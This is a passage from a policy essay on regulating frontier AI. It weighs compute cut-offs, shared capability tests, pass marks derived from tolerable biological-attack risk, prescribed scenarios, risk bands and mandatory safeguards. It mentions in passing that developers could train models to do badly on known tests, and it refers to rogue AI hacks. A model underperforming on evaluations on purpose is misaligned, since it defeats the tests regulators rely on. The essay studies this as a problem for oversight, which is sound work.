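The higher cut-off already misses many of the models it was meant for. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's internal training data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One user in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the count includes the later stages of training, and another points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than that.

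Outsiders can also be badly wrong about compute, so a regulator would need the developer's records. Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cut-off of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs and put leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). That may be right for the largest models, but it is more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models used.

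Sacks objected that a low cut-off would burden small developers and give richer ones an edge. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) avoids much of this problem by combining a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations with a test of size. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. This exempts start-ups, including those that train dangerous models cheaply.

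Lowering the cut-off every year would help for a while. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. After two years, a regulator would have to lower a cut-off of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to about 10<sup>25</sup> to catch models of the same ability, and would then catch many harmless models too.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using a measure closer to a model's ability: pretraining loss, a score for how well the model predicts text after the first stage of training, where lower is better. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

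Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. Developers who faced a limit on loss could do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns might make models harder to align. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable.

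Compute still works as a way to decide which developers a rule covers, as bank size does in Basel's rules. A mistake there means some unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection. Compute is much worse as a limit on danger than Basel's business indicator, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, while the income associated with a given amount of banking business does not.

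### Common capability thresholds

Under a common threshold, every developer would run the same tests for dangerous abilities and add safeguards at the same score. Now each company picks its own tests and pass marks. In its policy, Anthropic lists both the safeguards it plans to adopt and those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide ones. A regulator could bind every developer at once, so that none would have to commit alone.

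Using the same test does not guarantee comparable results. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so whether testers conclude that it can do the task depends on how many attempts they allow. It also depends on the tools they give it. A regulator would have to set generous standards for both, because a criminal can keep trying.

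Developers could also train a model to do badly on a known test while it stays useful for similar work. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more realistic kind of test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model. This kind of test is harder to game than an exam, but recruiting volunteers takes time, and the developer may have a better model by the time it finishes.

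Even good tests become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### From a tolerable risk to a test score

Somebody also has to choose the pass mark, which Koessler and colleagues would derive from a risk threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then models the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, starting with a few key scenarios because nobody can list them all. Finally, it finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. From then on, the developer only has to test whether a model has reached that level. The Basel Committee did something similar when it used loss models to design a formula that banks could apply without a model of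 their own.

Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Intelligence analysts expect 0.1 serious attempts a year, or one every ten years. For such small numbers, the added risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in their success rate, so the largest tolerable rise is:

0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

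If attackers now succeed 1% of the time, the model may raise this to 1.1%.

The analysts could easily be wrong about the number of attempts. If their estimate could be up to ten times too high or too low, the true figure lies between one attempt a year and one a century, and the limit on the success rate lies between 0.01 and 1 percentage point.

The calculation also assumes that the model attracts no new attackers. With a success rate of 1%, a 10% increase in attempts would add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk and use up the whole allowance, even if the model gave nobody any practical help.

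To get a pass mark, the regulator has to connect the success rate to a test. Suppose experts estimate how much models with different scores on a laboratory skills test would help an attacker:

| Model's score | Rise in attackers' success rate | Share of the rise that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02 points | None |
| 60% | 0.1 points | None |
| 80% | 0.5 points | 80% |
| 100% | 2.5 points | 96% |

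The capability threshold is a score of 60%. Above it, the developer may release the model only with safeguards strong enough to bring the rise back to 0.1 points. But the tenfold uncertainty about attempts means the right threshold could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%, even if the experts' estimates in the table are exactly right.

A trial can't check those estimates directly. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 participants. If a trial had 150 people, half of them with access to a model, and a success rate of about 5%, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is 70 times the 0.1-point limit. Reliably detecting a rise of 0.1 points would take about 750,000 people in each group, and a rise of 1 point would take about 8,000. Even if none of the 75 people with access to the model succeeded, their true success rate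 could still be as high as 4%.

Trials are more useful when they cover a single step of an attack. Suppose that someone who masters the laboratory work has a 1 in 100 chance of completing everything else an attack requires. The model could then be allowed to raise laboratory success by up to 10 percentage points, an increase that a trial with about 270 people could reliably detect. But that limit depends on the 1 in 100 figure, which no trial has tested. If the true figure is 1 in 10, the limit falls to 1 percentage point, and the trial is much too small to reliably detect an increase of that size.

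The derivation is still worth doing. It shows that the number of attackers matters as much as the test score, and intelligence agencies know more about attackers than developers do. A regulator could also derive the pass mark once for the whole industry, and would have less reason than a developer to prefer a high one. If the regulator chose 31% to be cautious, companies could identify the assumption responsible and dispute it.

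### Prescribed scenarios

Regulators could instead prescribe the whole calculation, much as the Federal Reserve does in its stress tests. Suppose a regulator assumes that criminals make 2,000 ransomware attempts against hospitals each year and that each success costs $1 million. A developer would only have to measure how much its model raises the chance of success and how much of that increase its safeguards prevent. If the unprotected model adds 3 percentage points and the safeguards block two-thirds of that, leaving 1 percentage point, the added damage is 2,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $20 million a year.

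That figure may be far from the truth. If criminals really make 20,000 attempts, every developer's result is ten times too low. But a model that scores $20 million still adds half as much damage in this scenario as one that scores $40 million, so the regulator can rank developers without knowing the true number of attempts. It can also rerun the calculation, and developers have fewer assumptions to choose in their own favour. Having several teams assess the same model would show which assumptions most need fixing.

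Developers will prepare for the attacks on the list and may neglect the rest. A regulator can change the scenarios each year and keep some secret until the test, but it can't include a danger nobody has thought of. Legal definitions have the same limit. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the veto a mistake.

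### Probability bands

A developer might be able to defend a likelihood range of "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000" even if it can't defend a precise estimate like 1 in 37,000. Koessler and colleagues describe such ranges as semi-quantitative. Many industries combine likelihood and severity ranges in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination a rating, such as "acceptable" or "intolerable".

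If the bands were defined by numbers, readers could tell roughly how much the risk had risen when a rating like Anthropic's moved from "very low" to "low". The definitions would also remain usable as models change, since "1 in 10,000" means the same thing for every model.

Sorting risk estimates into bands does not make them more accurate. Suppose an estimate's 95% range runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it, and each band covers a factor of ten. The estimate will fall in the right band only about 60% of the time, though nearly all the misses will be in a neighbouring band. A regulator should therefore avoid attaching very different consequences to neighbouring bands. For example, one band might require an outside review and the next a delay, with a ban only in bands further up.

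A cell can also cover very different risks. If it combines a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, expected deaths range from 1 to 100 a year. Outsiders can hardly check which side of a boundary a risk falls on, so a developer near the edge will be tempted to choose the lower-risk side.

### Safeguards that every developer must have

The remaining candidate is to require specific safeguards without estimating risk. A developer could be required to protect its model's weights from theft however likely it thinks theft is, just as an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at take-off. Anthropic's framework would require a security programme that covers weights, training systems and insiders, and that includes regular attempts by testers to break in. Developers would tell the government what kinds of weakness the testers found and whether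 they had fixed them.

Outsiders can check this sort of requirement better than they can check any probability estimate. If 10 of 20 break-in attempts succeed, the security is bad. If all 20 fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 15%. This is weak evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against a skilled intelligence service, but it comes from testing the actual safeguard.

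Koessler and colleagues mention broader principles of safe design that could also become requirements, such as keeping backups, dividing decisions among several people, and building systems that fail gracefully. A regulator would have to make these testable, for example by replacing the vague "fail gracefully" with a time limit for halting a model's output, like OpenAI's 35 seconds.

California is moving towards a standardised approach. In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 itself leaves companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify their claims. That makes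 sense while nobody knows which practices work best. But a regulator needs a common minimum to stop a company from designing weak practices and following them faithfully.

### A binding minimum with estimates on top

Bank regulators kept a simple legal minimum for capital and left banks to use their own models for planning and for discussions with supervisors. An AI version could use compute and company size to decide which developers the rules cover. Every covered developer would need basic safeguards, and any model that crossed a common capability threshold would need stronger ones. Each developer would also estimate its own risk by any method it could defend and submit the estimate for outside review.

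The estimates could add to the requirements but never reduce them:

| | Developer's estimate is within its tolerance | Developer's estimate is above its tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Model is below the capability threshold | Basic safeguards | Basic safeguards, and a reviewer can ask for more |
| Model is above the capability threshold | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards, and release waits for the review |

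The bottom left cell will annoy developers, because a company may have good evidence that its model is harmless despite a high test score and would still have to install the safeguards. American banks made much the same complaint about their scenarios. The complaint was fair, but AI developers have even less data than the banks did, so the stricter rule seems right for now. The estimates are most useful in the top right cell, where they can reveal a danger that the common tests miss.

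The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards gives a rough test of this design. An inspector who sent forbidden requests every month would have had a good chance of finding the gap within weeks if the tests included chats with contractors, where the filters were off. Testing only the public product would have found nothing. The minimum therefore works only if somebody tests the safeguards wherever people use the model.

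Anthropic's framework contains many parts of this design. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full version, test the most capable models and publish its own view, including any disagreement about the level of risk. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

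The framework also lists ways to give these reviews some force. In one version, a government agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models, but only for listed violations. The agency could not act just because it thought the risk was too high. One listed violation occurs if the developer or the evaluator finds that the models pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

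This limits arbitrary decisions, but a developer that honestly reports a significant risk gives the agency grounds to stop it, while one that reports a low risk can be stopped only if the evaluator disagrees. The framework also doesn't define "significant" numerically. It comes from a company that its rules would bind, although it is stricter than much of current law.

### Ticking boxes and filing reports

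A simple minimum requirement can lead developers to put compliance ahead of safety. Suppose a developer has $100 million to spend, and two safeguards each cost that much. The required one would halve a danger that makes up 10% of the developer's total risk, reducing the total by 5%. The other, which nobody requires, would halve a danger that makes up 60% of the total, reducing it by 30%. The developer will buy the required safeguard, even though the other would reduce total risk six times as much.

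Regulators could let developers substitute a better safeguard, but comparing the two would require the risk estimates that the minimum was supposed to avoid. A short minimum is safer. It should include measures that nearly every developer needs, such as protecting weights and testing filters, and leave most of the safety budget free. A long list would also take longer to update, so developers would still be installing safeguards that new models had made obsolete.

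Conversely, developers may ignore risk estimates that have no consequences. A company can publish a careful report with a worryingly high estimate and still release the model the next day. But stricter consequences for high estimates give the company more reason to understate the risk, so readers should trust low estimates less.

A modest cost for exceeding the risk limit may be the best compromise. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $10 million. If an estimate above the limit triggers a 30-day outside review, reporting a high estimate honestly costs $300 million. If it triggers a one-year ban, the cost is $3.65 billion, and the financial incentive to understate the risk is about twelve times larger. The review still gives outsiders a chance to object before release. For it to be effective, the regulator would need the power to extend the delay or require more safeguards when the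 review found a serious problem.

As another protection, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company ask separate people about separate stages of a biological attack, from forming the idea to releasing the weapon, rather than asking each assessor for the total risk. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily steer the total below the limit. Someone independent should still check that the stages fit together.

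Regulators could also borrow a rule from the AMA, which required banks to use their risk models in daily management. An AI developer would have to list the decisions it had changed because of its risk estimate, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard. If it listed none for two years while its AI systems became far more capable, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt that it was using the estimate.
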